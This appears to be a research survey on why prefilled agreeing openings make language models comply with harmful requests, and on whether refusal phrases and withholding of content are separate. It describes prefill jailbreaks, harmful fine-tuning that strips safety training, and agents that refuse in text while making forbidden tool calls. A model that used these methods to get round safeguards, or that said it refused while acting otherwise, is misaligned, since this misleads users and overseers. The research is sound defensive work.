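In a prefill, researchers write the first words of a model's answer and the model continues from there. If those words agree to help, many models go on to help, even with requests they would otherwise refuse almost every time. Without a prefill, researchers can't choose the opening, and a model that normally refuses a request will rarely begin by agreeing to it.

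Prefilling the answer is a useful experiment because it leaves the prompt unchanged. In an ordinary language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the states the model computes while reading the prompt are the same with or without the fixed words. Any change in behaviour must therefore arise in the answer, either as the model processes the fixed words or as it writes what follows. Adversarial prompts don't allow this inference because they change the text the model judges.

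### Complying with a request it registers as harmful

Kwon gave four small open models 100 harmful requests each, with and without fixing the first few words of the reply to agree. A probe read the model's state at the last token of the prompt and scored the request's harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Refused without a fixed opening | Refused with an agreeing opening | Harm score of harmful requests it complied with | Harm score of harmless requests |
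|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The harm scores were high before the prefill was added, so the models had represented the requests as harmful and complied anyway. A failure to detect harm therefore doesn't explain the compliance. The scores also stayed high with the prefill, but that adds no evidence because the probe reads a state that the prefill can't affect.

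Kwon detected refusals by phrase search, so some of the apparent compliance could have been nonsense. To check, Kwon examined 50 longer answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, of which 48 contained no refusal. An automated rule found harmful instructions in 36 of the 48, and reading the other 12 by hand raised the total with coherent harmful content to 45. Some models said the activity was illegal and then described it in full.

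The model answers nearly every request after an opening this strong, which leaves little variation for the harm score to predict. After the milder opening from Kwon's search for a refusal direction, the model refused some requests and helped with others. The harm score predicted which ones it would refuse, with an AUC of 0.72 at the best layer, while a request's length and number of alarming words predicted almost nothing. Apparently the harm signal still affects the decision, but a strongly agreeing opening outweighs it. The sample was small, though, and Kwon didn't hold the requests' topic or severity constant.

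### Adding the harm signal back

If the opening outweighs the harm signal, strengthening that signal during the answer should bring refusals back. Kwon added the harmfulness direction at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B as the model processed the agreeing opening and wrote the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| The onset of the answer only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
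| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Everywhere | 41% |
| Everywhere, at half strength | 0% |

Part of this effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. In a separate run at the same layer and strength, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 48% of the time, while 24 random directions of equal size averaged 14%, though the most effective of them reached 60%. On requests that Kwon hadn't used to compute the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. So the harm signal influences refusal here, but nearly a third of the restored refusals could be a response to any disturbance of that size.

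Intervening in the first half of the answer works better largely because that half includes the fixed words. It also included about seven tokens the model had written, while the second half included no fixed words. When Kwon intervened only on the tokens the model had written, refusals never rose above 3%, even early in the answer. Intervening on the fixed words and one token after them produced 10% refusals, and continuing through the first half produced 57% in that run. The intervention therefore has to change how the model represents the agreeing words and continue for several tokens afterwards.

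Refusals are also harder to restore when the fixed opening commits the model more strongly to helping. The added direction brought back refusals 86% of the time after a one-word agreement, but only 6% to 12% of the time after a longer opening that promised detailed help.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which studied refusal across languages in a multilingual model, also found that an intervention restored refusals only when it was repeated. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the gain had vanished by layer 18. Adding the direction at every token the model generated restored refusals, with a recovery rate of 0.65.

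Kwon got a stronger result by replacing the model's whole internal state at the start of the answer with its average state at the end of harmful prompts. Refusals returned 97% to 100% of the time. But the average state from harmless prompts worked just as well, so the effect did not depend on the prompts being harmful, and Kwon classed it as general disruption.

Inserting the state a model has at the end of a prompt may do more than cause disruption. At that point the model is about to begin an answer, so inserting the state may restart the answer with the harmful request still in its context. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, report results that fit this reading. They gave four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, and on one set of requests the models continued it harmfully more than 90% of the time. When they then inserted start-of-turn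 formatting tokens, as Zhang and colleagues had done, harmful continuations fell to between 0% and 14.7%. The models could still refuse after 500 tokens of compliance, once something interrupted the text they were continuing.

### Transferring a refusing state

In another experiment, Kwon went beyond the harmfulness direction and transferred the whole difference between a refusing state and a complying one. Kwon recorded Qwen2.5-1.5B's average state early in its answers to 260 harmful requests, first without a fixed opening, when it refused, and then with the agreeing opening, when it complied:

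transferred vector = average state when refusing − average state when complying

Kwon then added this vector to the model's state as it answered 100 other harmful requests with the agreeing opening in place. Adding it only at the start of the answer raised refusals from about 0% to 13%, adding it over the first half raised them to 74%, and adding it throughout raised them to 78%. A random vector of the same length produced no refusals. In Phi-3-mini, the same method produced refusals 69% of the time, compared with 2% for a random vector. Harmful content fell as refusals rose, so in this experiment the vector restored both the refusal wording and the withholding of harmful content.

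When Kwon applied the transferred vector to harmless requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. This suggests that the vector's effect depends on what the user asked, and that it doesn't simply force an apology onto any text.

But the two averages describe the model's state while writing very different texts, an apology and a set of instructions. Their difference includes wording, tone and content, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. It does show that an answer that opens by agreeing can still change course in its first few tokens.

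The random vector is also a weaker control than the one that undid the earlier result. That control used a meaningful state, taken from harmless prompts, and it worked as well as the state from harmful prompts. Kwon doesn't report a comparable test, which would build a second vector from answers to harmless requests, with and without a fixed opening, and check whether it also brings back refusals.

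### Cutting attention to the fixed words

Those two experiments add something to the model, while Kwon's third removes the connection that carries information from the opening to later tokens. At each new token, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can reach and fetches information from each in proportion to its weight. The fixed words received about 0.08 of this weight on average. To weaken a connection, Kwon added ln(1 − λ) to the score that determines its weight, and the model then rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. Setting λ to 1 removes the connection.

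Suppose the attention weights are 0.50 on the user's request, 0.42 on formatting tokens and 0.08 on the fixed words. Cutting attention to the fixed words changes the weights to 0.54, 0.46 and 0. The model can still attend to everything else, including the words it has generated so far.

As a control, Kwon removed the same total weight from other tokens in the prompt. Before running the experiment on 100 harmful requests, Kwon published the predictions and what would count against them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

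| Attention to the fixed words | Refusals | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3% | 51% |
| Cut in the first half of the answer | 24% | 18% |
| Cut throughout the answer | 29% | 3% |
| Cut in the second half | 4% | 53% |
| Halved in the first half | 3% | 49% |
| Intact, with equal weight cut elsewhere | 1% | 50% |

The cut reduced harmful content far more than the control did, but only when it covered the early part of the answer. By the second half, the model had written enough harmful text to continue from that text without using the opening. In Phi-3-mini, refusals rose from 1% to 25% with the early cut and stayed at 1% with the control.

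The effect on refusals is partial, since the model still didn't refuse most requests. One reason is that the cut can't affect the first token the model writes. The model computes that token from its state at the last fixed word, which already reflects the opening. Later tokens can then pick up the agreement indirectly from the first one. The experiment therefore measures how the opening continues to influence the answer after the first token, but not how that influence begins.

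### The same cut in a base model

Cutting attention to the agreeing words might have worked for either of two reasons. The words might switch off a safety mechanism, which recovers once the model can no longer attend to them. Or the model might simply be continuing a reply that has begun to help, as any text predictor would. Testing a base model could help distinguish these explanations. It has had no safety training, so it should have no such mechanism to recover, and the cut should have little effect if the first explanation is right.

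Kwon repeated the experiment on the base versions of two Qwen2.5 models and measured harmful content.

| Attention to the fixed words | Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Qwen2.5-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 64% | 68% |
| Cut in the first half of the answer | 25% | 30% |
| Cut in the second half | 61% | 68% |
| Intact, with equal weight cut elsewhere | 64% | 66% |

The early cut reduced harmful content by 39 percentage points in the smaller base model and by 33 in its chat version. Both models showed the same pattern across conditions. Ordinary continuation is enough to hold a model that never had safety training to a harmful answer, so an agreeing opening evidently doesn't need to disable anything to have that effect. A further test on the MLPs in the 1.5B base model found a similar but smaller dependence on the opening.

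Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, so the argument is not quite right to assume that they have no refusal mechanism. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) also reports some refusals in the base versions of all three models it studied. Arditi and colleagues found that base models' internal states already line up with the refusal direction on harmful prompts, and suggested that safety training repurposes an existing representation. So the cut might have revived a weak tendency to refuse even in Kwon's base models.

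A measurement of next-token probabilities makes that unlikely to be the main effect. Kwon calculated how much of the probability that the cut took away from complying words went to refusing words:

share redirected = rise in probability of refusing words / fall in probability of complying words

Refusal words received 0.24 of the lost probability in the chat version of the 1.5B model and 0.03 in the base version. In the base model, almost all of it went to words that neither complied nor refused. Kwon concludes that safety training adds a small pull towards refusal on top of the general mechanism.

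The eightfold difference between the shares overstates the chat model's pull towards refusal. Complying words lost 5.6 percentage points in the chat model and 17 in the base model, so refusing words gained about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. The measurement also doesn't show whether the opening had been suppressing that pull or whether refusal was simply the next most likely thing to write.

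### Content that disappears without a refusal

When Kwon cut attention throughout the answer, harmful content fell to 3% but refusals rose only to 29%, so at least 68% of answers were counted as neither. The cut did not cause all of these, since at least 46% of answers were already counted as neither with attention intact. That share was high partly because the answers were very short and the automated rule misses some harmful content.

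Harmful content disappeared from at least 48 of the 100 answers, but at most 29 contained a refusal afterwards. So at least 19 answers lost their harmful content without gaining a refusal phrase.

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B shows the separation more clearly. With the agreeing opening, it refused 24% of harmful requests and gave harmful instructions in 16% of its answers. The early cut reduced harmful instructions to 0%, compared with 23% under the control cut, but refusals also fell to 20%. Anyone who counted only refusal phrases would have concluded that the early cut failed.

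Kwon also found that the model could withhold harmful content without a refusal phrase in a simpler test that left its internals unchanged. Kwon kept the harmful requests but fixed the start of the response to agree to write a poem. Qwen2.5-1.5B then gave no harmful instructions and almost never refused. It continued the harmless text it had been given, much as it continues a harmful one.

These results meet one of the two behavioural predictions of a double dissociation, that a model can withhold content without refusing in words. But they don't show that the model has a separate control for withholding. If the model in the heron example lost track of the conversation and wrote about the weather, it would withhold the code word only by accident. Kwon's cut may have worked in much the same way, by removing the text that the model was continuing.

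Kwon's experiment lacks two measurements that would help to settle this. The first is what the model wrote in the answers that contained neither a refusal nor harmful content. Kwon measured coherence as the proportion of different tokens in an answer, which stayed at 0.96 or above, but a list of unrelated words would also pass that check. The second is whether the cut makes harmless answers less useful. When Kwon applied it to 24 harmless requests, refusals rose only from 0% to 4%, but Kwon didn't report whether the answers were still useful. If the cut also stopped the model from explaining how to bake bread, it would be removing whatever content should follow the opening, harmful or not.

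Harmful content fell by more than half in the base model, which has almost no tendency to refuse, so the drop can happen without a safety function. In these experiments, the content seems to depend on what text the model is continuing, and safety training mostly affects whether a refusal phrase replaces that content.

### A refusal signal that fades

Kwon worked alone and mostly studied models below four billion parameters. The study by Yang and colleagues is the closest independent check. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a state in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to produce. They built a refusal signal from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They used the models' states on harmless requests and answers as the zero point.

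Both signals weakened as the models moved through the fixed words. By the end of them, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen in harmless answers, but the harmfulness signal was still detectable. Once the model began generating its own words, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in attempts that failed to produce a harmful answer than in those that succeeded.

Yang and colleagues then restored the refusal signal whenever it dropped below a target based on the model's state just before the fixed words. For comparison, they applied the same rule along random directions. The table shows the share of harmful answers after a short agreeing opening.

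| Model | No intervention | Random directions | Refusal signal restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 45.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the refusal signal had a clear effect that random changes did not. In Gemma, random directions worked almost as well, so the Gemma result is not evidence about refusal in particular.

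Restoring the directions kept harmful content out of the answers, even though the directions came from the vocabulary of refusing. This is evidence against fully separate controls for saying the refusal phrase and withholding the content, and it is stronger than Kwon's evidence from the transferred state, which mixed wording with content. Its obvious weakness is that the intervention acts at every token, and a model pushed towards "sorry" and "cannot" throughout its answer has little chance to write anything else. Yang and colleagues scored the answers to harmful requests for content, not refusal, so their figures don't show how many of the safe answers declined in words.

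The fading signal could reflect ordinary continuation. Once a text has begun to help, "sorry" becomes an unlikely next word for any text predictor, and a lens that decodes upcoming words will show the change. Kwon found the same problem with a similar measurement. The harm signal at the start of the answer fell from 2.80 to 0.22 when the opening agreed to help, which looked as if the refusal decision had weakened. But it fell further, to −0.82, when the fixed words introduced a fun fact. Kwon concluded that the measurement reflected the words at that position and stopped treating it as evidence about the decision. Yang and colleagues used only agreeing or harmful fixed openings, so their study would benefit from a neutral one.

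### Competition between continuing and refusing

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) argues that a model detects harm in its answer as it writes, but its tendency to produce fluent, consistent text keeps it from acting on what it detects. The warnings that models sometimes attach to harmful answers are part of the evidence that they detect the harm.

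Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied how the tendency to continue a text competes with the tendency to refuse in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used adversarial prompts that exploit the tendency to continue, and examined attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. Disabling what they call safety heads made harmful answers more common, while disabling what they call continuation heads made them rarer.

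This supports the continuation account but seems to contradict Kwon, who silenced each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn and never saw refusals drop. The two studies used different models and different prompts, and the prompts may matter more. Kwon used plain harmful requests, which the model refuses every time, so losing one head might weaken the refusal but not enough to make the model comply. Deng and colleagues used prompts that already succeeded part of the time, so a small change could alter the outcome.

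The safety heads also worked differently in the two models. Deng and colleagues ran a version of the judgement-flipping test, in which the model has to give an agreeing word for a harmful request. Silencing the safety heads in Llama-2 cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so they appear to help recognise harm. Silencing them in Qwen2.5 changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues take this to mean that Qwen's safety heads promote refusal so strongly that the model gives the refusing word even when the agreeing one is correct. If so, continuation competes with recognition of harm in Llama-2 and with refusal in Qwen2.5.

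### Whether larger models take the words as their own

The continuation account assumes the model treats the fixed words like words it wrote itself. G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *From Simulation to Enaction* by measuring entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%.

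Chat models were more certain when reading answers they had written themselves than when reading answers by other models. This gap grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion. The base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed almost no gap.

Two of Kwon's four main models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and models that small hardly distinguish their own text from other text. A much larger chat model might respond to the fixed words as text it didn't write. That would also weaken the base-model control at larger sizes, because the base and chat versions would no longer process the opening in the same way. However, lower certainty is not the same as refusal, and G. and Lindsey weren't trying to explain safety failures.

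In Kwon's figures, the prefill was somewhat less effective on larger models. With the agreeing opening in place, the 1.5B Qwen model refused 3% of the time, the 3B model 5% and the 7B model 24%. Phi-3-mini refused 0% of the time and the 14B Phi-3-medium 15%. Better safety training could explain this as easily as self-recognition could, and even the larger models complied most of the time.

Some recent models openly disown words that researchers have written for them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to continue a conversation where the assistant had already boasted of committing fraud. It replied that it was an AI assistant made by Anthropic and did not take up the role. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, and the planted text was a complete earlier turn, not the opening of the current answer. They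 also point out that behavioural tests alone can't easily distinguish a model that has detected planted text from one that would have resisted it anyway.

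## When an opening refusal is followed by the refused content

Many models go on helping when their answer opens by agreeing to help. Researchers have also tried the opposite, starting the model's answer with a refusal and checking whether it then withholds the content. The refusal phrase can cause withholding by itself if a model with no refusal training withholds the content, but the phrase isn't enough if a model goes on to give the content anyway.

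### Refusing openings in base models

Qi and colleagues gave two base models the 330 harmful instructions from their benchmark, with and without a few words of refusal at the start of the answer. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Fixed opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
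| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Every opening removed at least three quarters of the harmful answers, and the most explicit one removed nearly all of them. We would expect the difference between those two rows if the model is just continuing the text, because an apology can introduce many kinds of sentence, but little other than a refusal follows "I apologize, but I cannot". The table counts harmful answers, not complete refusals, so some of the other answers may have been useless rambling.

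A newer test measured refusal and harm separately. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Olmo-3-7B the 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests in XSTest. With no fixed opening, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones, and 27.3% of its responses to unsafe requests were harmful. With "I'm sorry" as the fixed opening, it refused more than 99% of the unsafe requests and about 89% of the safe ones, and only 0.1% of its responses to unsafe requests were harmful.

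The harm figure is more reliable here than the refusal figure. The classifier's input included the fixed apology along with the rest of the response, which may have made a refusal label more likely. But the classifier labelled harm separately, so harmful content followed the apology in at most 0.1% of the responses.

The safe requests show that this withholding doesn't depend on recognising harm. One was how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model answered all eight times without a fixed opening, but refused seven times out of eight after the apology. Two Qwen3 base models responded similarly to the apology. The phrase can therefore cause withholding because the model is continuing the text as usual, which is also how Kwon explained the effect of agreeing openings on base models.

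### Where the phrase gets its effect

Wang and colleagues mainly studied mathematics, and one of their maths experiments shows that an opening word can get its effect from the text that followed it in training, regardless of its meaning. Worked reasoning in Olmo's training data often begins with "Okay", and making the model start its answers that way made it much better at maths problems. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for one stage of training and trained the model again. When its answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems in a standard set, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

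They didn't repeat this with refusals, but they found that after "I'm sorry", Olmo's internal states moved closer to those it had when reading training documents that contain refusals. If a refusal phrase gets its effect from training in the same way, later training could also remove that effect. Researchers have in fact trained models to open with a refusal and then answer.

The refusals in Olmo's training data may also explain why, like other base models, it refused many unsafe requests without a fixed opening.

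### Refusing openings in weakened models

Leong and colleagues found a much weaker effect in models whose safety training had been damaged. They fine-tuned two weakened versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one on harmful requests paired with compliant answers and the other on examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient assistant. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the original close to 1 and both weakened versions about 4.5.

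To get realistic openings, Leong and colleagues had the original model refuse each test request five times, then cut the refusals off at various lengths. The longer openings did more than apologise, and many had begun to explain why the request was unethical or illegal. Each weakened model then continued from these openings, and a safety classifier judged whether the result was unsafe. They reported a normalised unsafe rate:

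normalised unsafe rate = unsafe responses with the refusing opening / unsafe responses without it

If a model gave 80 unsafe responses without an opening and 40 with one, its rate would be 0.5. A rate of 0 would mean that the opening prevented every unsafe response, and a rate of 1 would mean that it made no difference. Dividing by the starting level allows comparison between models that were unsafe to different degrees, but the rate doesn't show what that level was, since a fall from 10 to 5 also gives 0.5.

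Even with refusing openings of up to 50 tokens, the rate stayed around 0.5. The new-identity model generally did worse than the one trained on harmful answers. Adding Llama-2's standard safety instructions to the prompt helped both models a little.

Applying the same calculation to Qi and colleagues' figures for the Llama-2 base model gives 0.24 (16.4 / 68.6) for "I cannot" and 0.03 for "I apologize, but I cannot". The weakened chat models therefore seem to have kept to a refusal less well than the base model they came from, even though their openings were much longer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges. If it holds, the fine-tuning both removed safety training and added a tendency to answer strong enough to override the usual pattern of continuing a refusal once it has begun.

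### What the weakened models had lost

Leong and colleagues looked for damage at each of their three stages of refusal.

| Stage | Trained on harmful answers | Given a new identity |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Clear signal from about layer 14, but much weaker after layer 19 | Almost the same as in the original model |
| Opening with a refusal | Score for "Sorry" as the first word fell by 10.3 | Score for "Sorry" fell by 5.1 |
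| Completing the refusal | Impaired | Generally more impaired |

These scores are logits, so a fall of 5.1 makes "Sorry" about 160 times less likely relative to a word whose score stayed the same, and a fall of 10.3 makes it about 30,000 times less likely. Both models had largely lost the ability to start a refusal. The test supplied a fixed opening, so it can separately show damage to their ability to complete one.

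The new-identity model's result is the more surprising of the two. The model still registered harm much as the original did, and the researchers had given it the refusal phrase, yet it was worse than the other model at leaving out unsafe content. One possible reason is that its fine-tuning had also taught it to begin each answer by introducing itself, so it may have started over with the introduction after the refusal phrase. The unsafe rates alone can't show whether this happened.

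It is less certain that the other model lost its ability to recognize harm. Leong and colleagues built their probes from the original model's internal states and applied them to the weakened versions. Such a probe will fail if the information has disappeared, but also if it now lies along a different direction.

Later work suggests that information about whether a request is harmful remains in the model after fine-tuning. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples and then trained new probes for each one. In the late layers, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97, even though the models complied with at least 96.9% of harmful requests on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models differed from Leong and colleagues' Llama-2, but the result fits what Zhao and colleagues found about such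 fine-tuning.

### Refusals that the model starts itself

A fixed opening is artificial because the model might never have written those words. Tian and colleagues also studied refusals that a weakened model began on its own. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing software, on harmful coding examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, it opened with a refusal and then produced harmful content.

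The researchers grouped the requests by the probability that the model would start with a refusal. The failure occurred in 9 of the 10 requests where this probability was between 0.3 and 0.6, in 52 of 68 where it was between 0.6 and 0.9, and in 22 of 32 where it was above 0.9. Even when the model was almost certain to begin by refusing, it still gave harmful content about two thirds of the time. The rate falls as the probability rises, but the groups are so small that the decline could be due to chance.

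This is strong evidence against measuring safety by the first word, at least in models fine-tuned on harmful data. It also fits a further experiment in which Tian and colleagues tried to protect five models during harmful fine-tuning. In one condition, they preserved each model's original probabilities for the first word of its answer and trained it to produce the first token of a refusal. The models then complied with 61.7% of harmful coding requests on average. When the researchers trained on the whole two-sentence refusal, compliance fell to 23.1%.

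### Consistency with an earlier refusal

A model's refusal also stays in the conversation when the user sends another message. If models tend to stay consistent with what they have written, a refusal in one turn should make them less likely to help in the next.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested a technique from social psychology on nine commercial models, using 60 pairs of requests. Someone using the technique makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one, which people grant more often than if they had heard only the smaller request. In a typical pair, the small request was for the model's opinion on which advertising agency was most complacent about known problems. The large request was to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool.

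The table gives the share of small requests that five of the models answered. The figures for an unrelated refusal come from a separate run, in which the other conditions gave results similar to those shown.

| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
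| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Haiku, GPT-5.6 and Gemini all became less willing after the larger request, as we would expect from consistency. But answering a harmless question about the same kind of institution reduced their willingness even more. So we can't attribute the drop to the refusal, since any earlier exchange might have caused it.

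Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 became more willing. Jordan suggests that a model stays consistent with the scope of its refusal, so one that has declined to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer a personal opinion. In support of this, all nine models answered the small request more often after a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated large one, although the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 0.7 percentage points.

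Part of the increase for Opus 5 arose because it didn't always refuse the large request, and sometimes gave much of the ranking. It answered the small request 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal, compared with at least 97% otherwise, so many of its answers to the small request came from conversations in which it had already started to help. Jordan still found an increase of 33.7 points when comparing only the conversations with a clear refusal and adjusting for which requests they involved.

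Opinions about advertising agencies are also very different from harmful instructions. Jordan ran a smaller test with requests from public refusal benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to help after being asked for a larger version of the request first. In conversations where the model refused the larger version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance was 16 points lower than when it was asked directly, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 28 points lower. Asking a harmless question first didn't have this effect on these requests, so consistency is a more plausible explanation here. Counting only the conversations with a refusal may still exaggerate the effect, because a model that refuses the larger version may have refused the smaller one anyway.

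A second turn is a looser test than a fixed opening because the model starts a new response to a new user message. It can keep to its earlier refusal by refusing again, whereas a model already partway through an answer has to keep the refused content out of the rest of it.

### From weakened models to intact ones

The results from base models and weakened models are compatible. A refusal phrase makes the refused content less likely to follow, but enough training on harmful answers can overcome that effect. The results from weakened models show that training can make a model state a refusal and then give the content anyway, though they don't show that an intact model controls the refusal phrase and the content separately.

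When a brain injury removes one ability and spares another, the spared ability must have been able to work without the lost one. The same inference doesn't hold for harmful fine-tuning, which teaches the model new behaviour as well as damaging the old. Before fine-tuning, one signal might have produced both the refusal phrase and the withholding of content. Afterwards, a new habit of answering could compete with that signal and override it once the model had written the opening words. The result would look like two separate controls even though the original model had only one.

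Models can also learn to withhold harmful content without being trained on a refusal phrase. *Refuse without Refusal* compares base models fine-tuned on different parts of the same safety answers. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on the reasons for refusing, it complied with 2% and 6% of the harmful requests in two benchmarks. When the training also included the refusal phrase, it complied with 2% in both. On two other benchmarks, of harmless requests that sound harmful, the model trained on reasons alone answered 71% and 60%, compared with 39% and 41% for the model also trained on the phrase.

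But instructions for an activity are also unlikely to begin by calling it "highly illegal and dangerous". A model that is only continuing the text in a likely way could therefore omit the instructions after those words, just as it does after "I'm sorry", so this experiment doesn't isolate a separate control either.

There is little direct evidence from intact models. Qi and colleagues tested refusing openings on the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, and none of the answers was harmful. But the rates of harmful answers without those openings were already 0% and 2.1%, so the openings could have lowered them very little.

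Jordan reports that GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. In the screening stage of the study, the model responded to 7,664 benchmark prompts with no fixed opening. A search for refusal phrases at the start of each response counted 32.8% as refusals, but two judges agreed on a refusal in only 20.9%, so at least 900 or so responses opened like a refusal without clearly being one.

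More than three quarters of those prompts came from sets labelled harmless, so many of these answers were probably appropriate. Others may have been partial answers, or cases where the judges disagreed. The search could also have matched openings such as "I'm sorry to hear that", which don't decline anything. Even so, GPT-5 mini seems less likely to keep refusing after a refusing opening than Olmo's base model, which refused most safe requests once its answer began with "I'm sorry".

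### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have made current, intact models open with a refusal and measured how often the refused content follows. Choosing requests for such an experiment is difficult because a well-trained model withholds plainly harmful content with or without the opening, as Llama-2 did. The requests need to be ones that the model answers some of the time, so that the opening can change how often it does.

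Researchers could collect three responses to each request: one the model writes freely, one that starts with a fixed refusal, and one that starts with a fixed neutral sentence of the same length. They would label each response for whether it refuses and whether it provides the requested content. The neutral opening would show how much of any change came merely from supplying the first words. Running the same test on the base model would show how much refusal training adds to ordinary continuation.

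The code word can show whether anything besides the phrase controls the content. Suppose the operator forbids the model to share "heron" in half of the conversations and allows it in the other half. In all of them, researchers start the answer with "I can't share that." and let the model continue. If the word appeared in 5% of answers when it was forbidden and 8% when it was allowed, the phrase would mostly control the content. If it appeared in 5% and 60%, the model would be correcting the refusal when sharing was allowed and still keeping the word secret when it was forbidden. The phrase couldn't account for that difference, because every answer would start with it.

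## Refusing in text while making the tool call

When a model acts as an agent, a single turn can contain both a message for the user and a tool call. The model writes them as one stream of tokens, with special tokens marking where the call starts and ends. If it declines to share the code word "heron" while emailing it to the user, the turn might contain:

- the message: "I can't share the code word."
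- the call: `send_email(to="user@example.com", body="heron")`

### Why refusal training may not reach the call

Refusal training mostly uses conversations without tools, where the model answers in prose. Suppose this training has made "I can't" score 4 points higher than "Sure" as the opening of a reply. If the operator then adds a mail tool, the model can also open with the token that starts a tool call, and separate training in tool use may have given that token a high score.

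| Opening | Score | Probability without the tool | Probability with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 4 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Start of a tool call | 6 | Not available | 87.9% |

The model is still more likely to begin with "I can't" than with "Sure", by the same margin as before, but it is even more likely to begin with a tool call, which wasn't an option in refusal training. At the end of a written refusal, the model can either stop or start a call, and the call can again be more likely.

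The model computes all three scores from the same internal state, so a strong refusal signal could also make the call less likely. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, suggest that it often doesn't. Under their "dual pathway hypothesis", writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate decisions, and safety training on text doesn't fully carry over to tool calls.

### Refusals and forbidden calls in the same run

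Cartagena and Teixeira built the GAP benchmark to measure how often a model's text and tool calls conflict. It covers six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. In each field, the model has four or five simulated tools and faces seven scenarios that ask for forbidden data, five of which use adversarial techniques. Two legitimate requests serve as controls. They tested six models with a neutral system prompt, one that told the model to check that any call was authorised, and one that encouraged it to use tools freely. This produced 17,420 usable runs, including 13,533 with forbidden requests.

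A run counts as a gap if both of these are true:

- the model's final message refuses and reveals no planted personal data
- the model attempted at least one forbidden call

Fixed rules, not a judge model, decide which calls are forbidden. The table gives percentages of the runs with forbidden requests.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, cautious prompt | Forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt | Gap, neutral | Gap, cautious | Gap, tool-encouraging |
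|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 84 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 76 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 75 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
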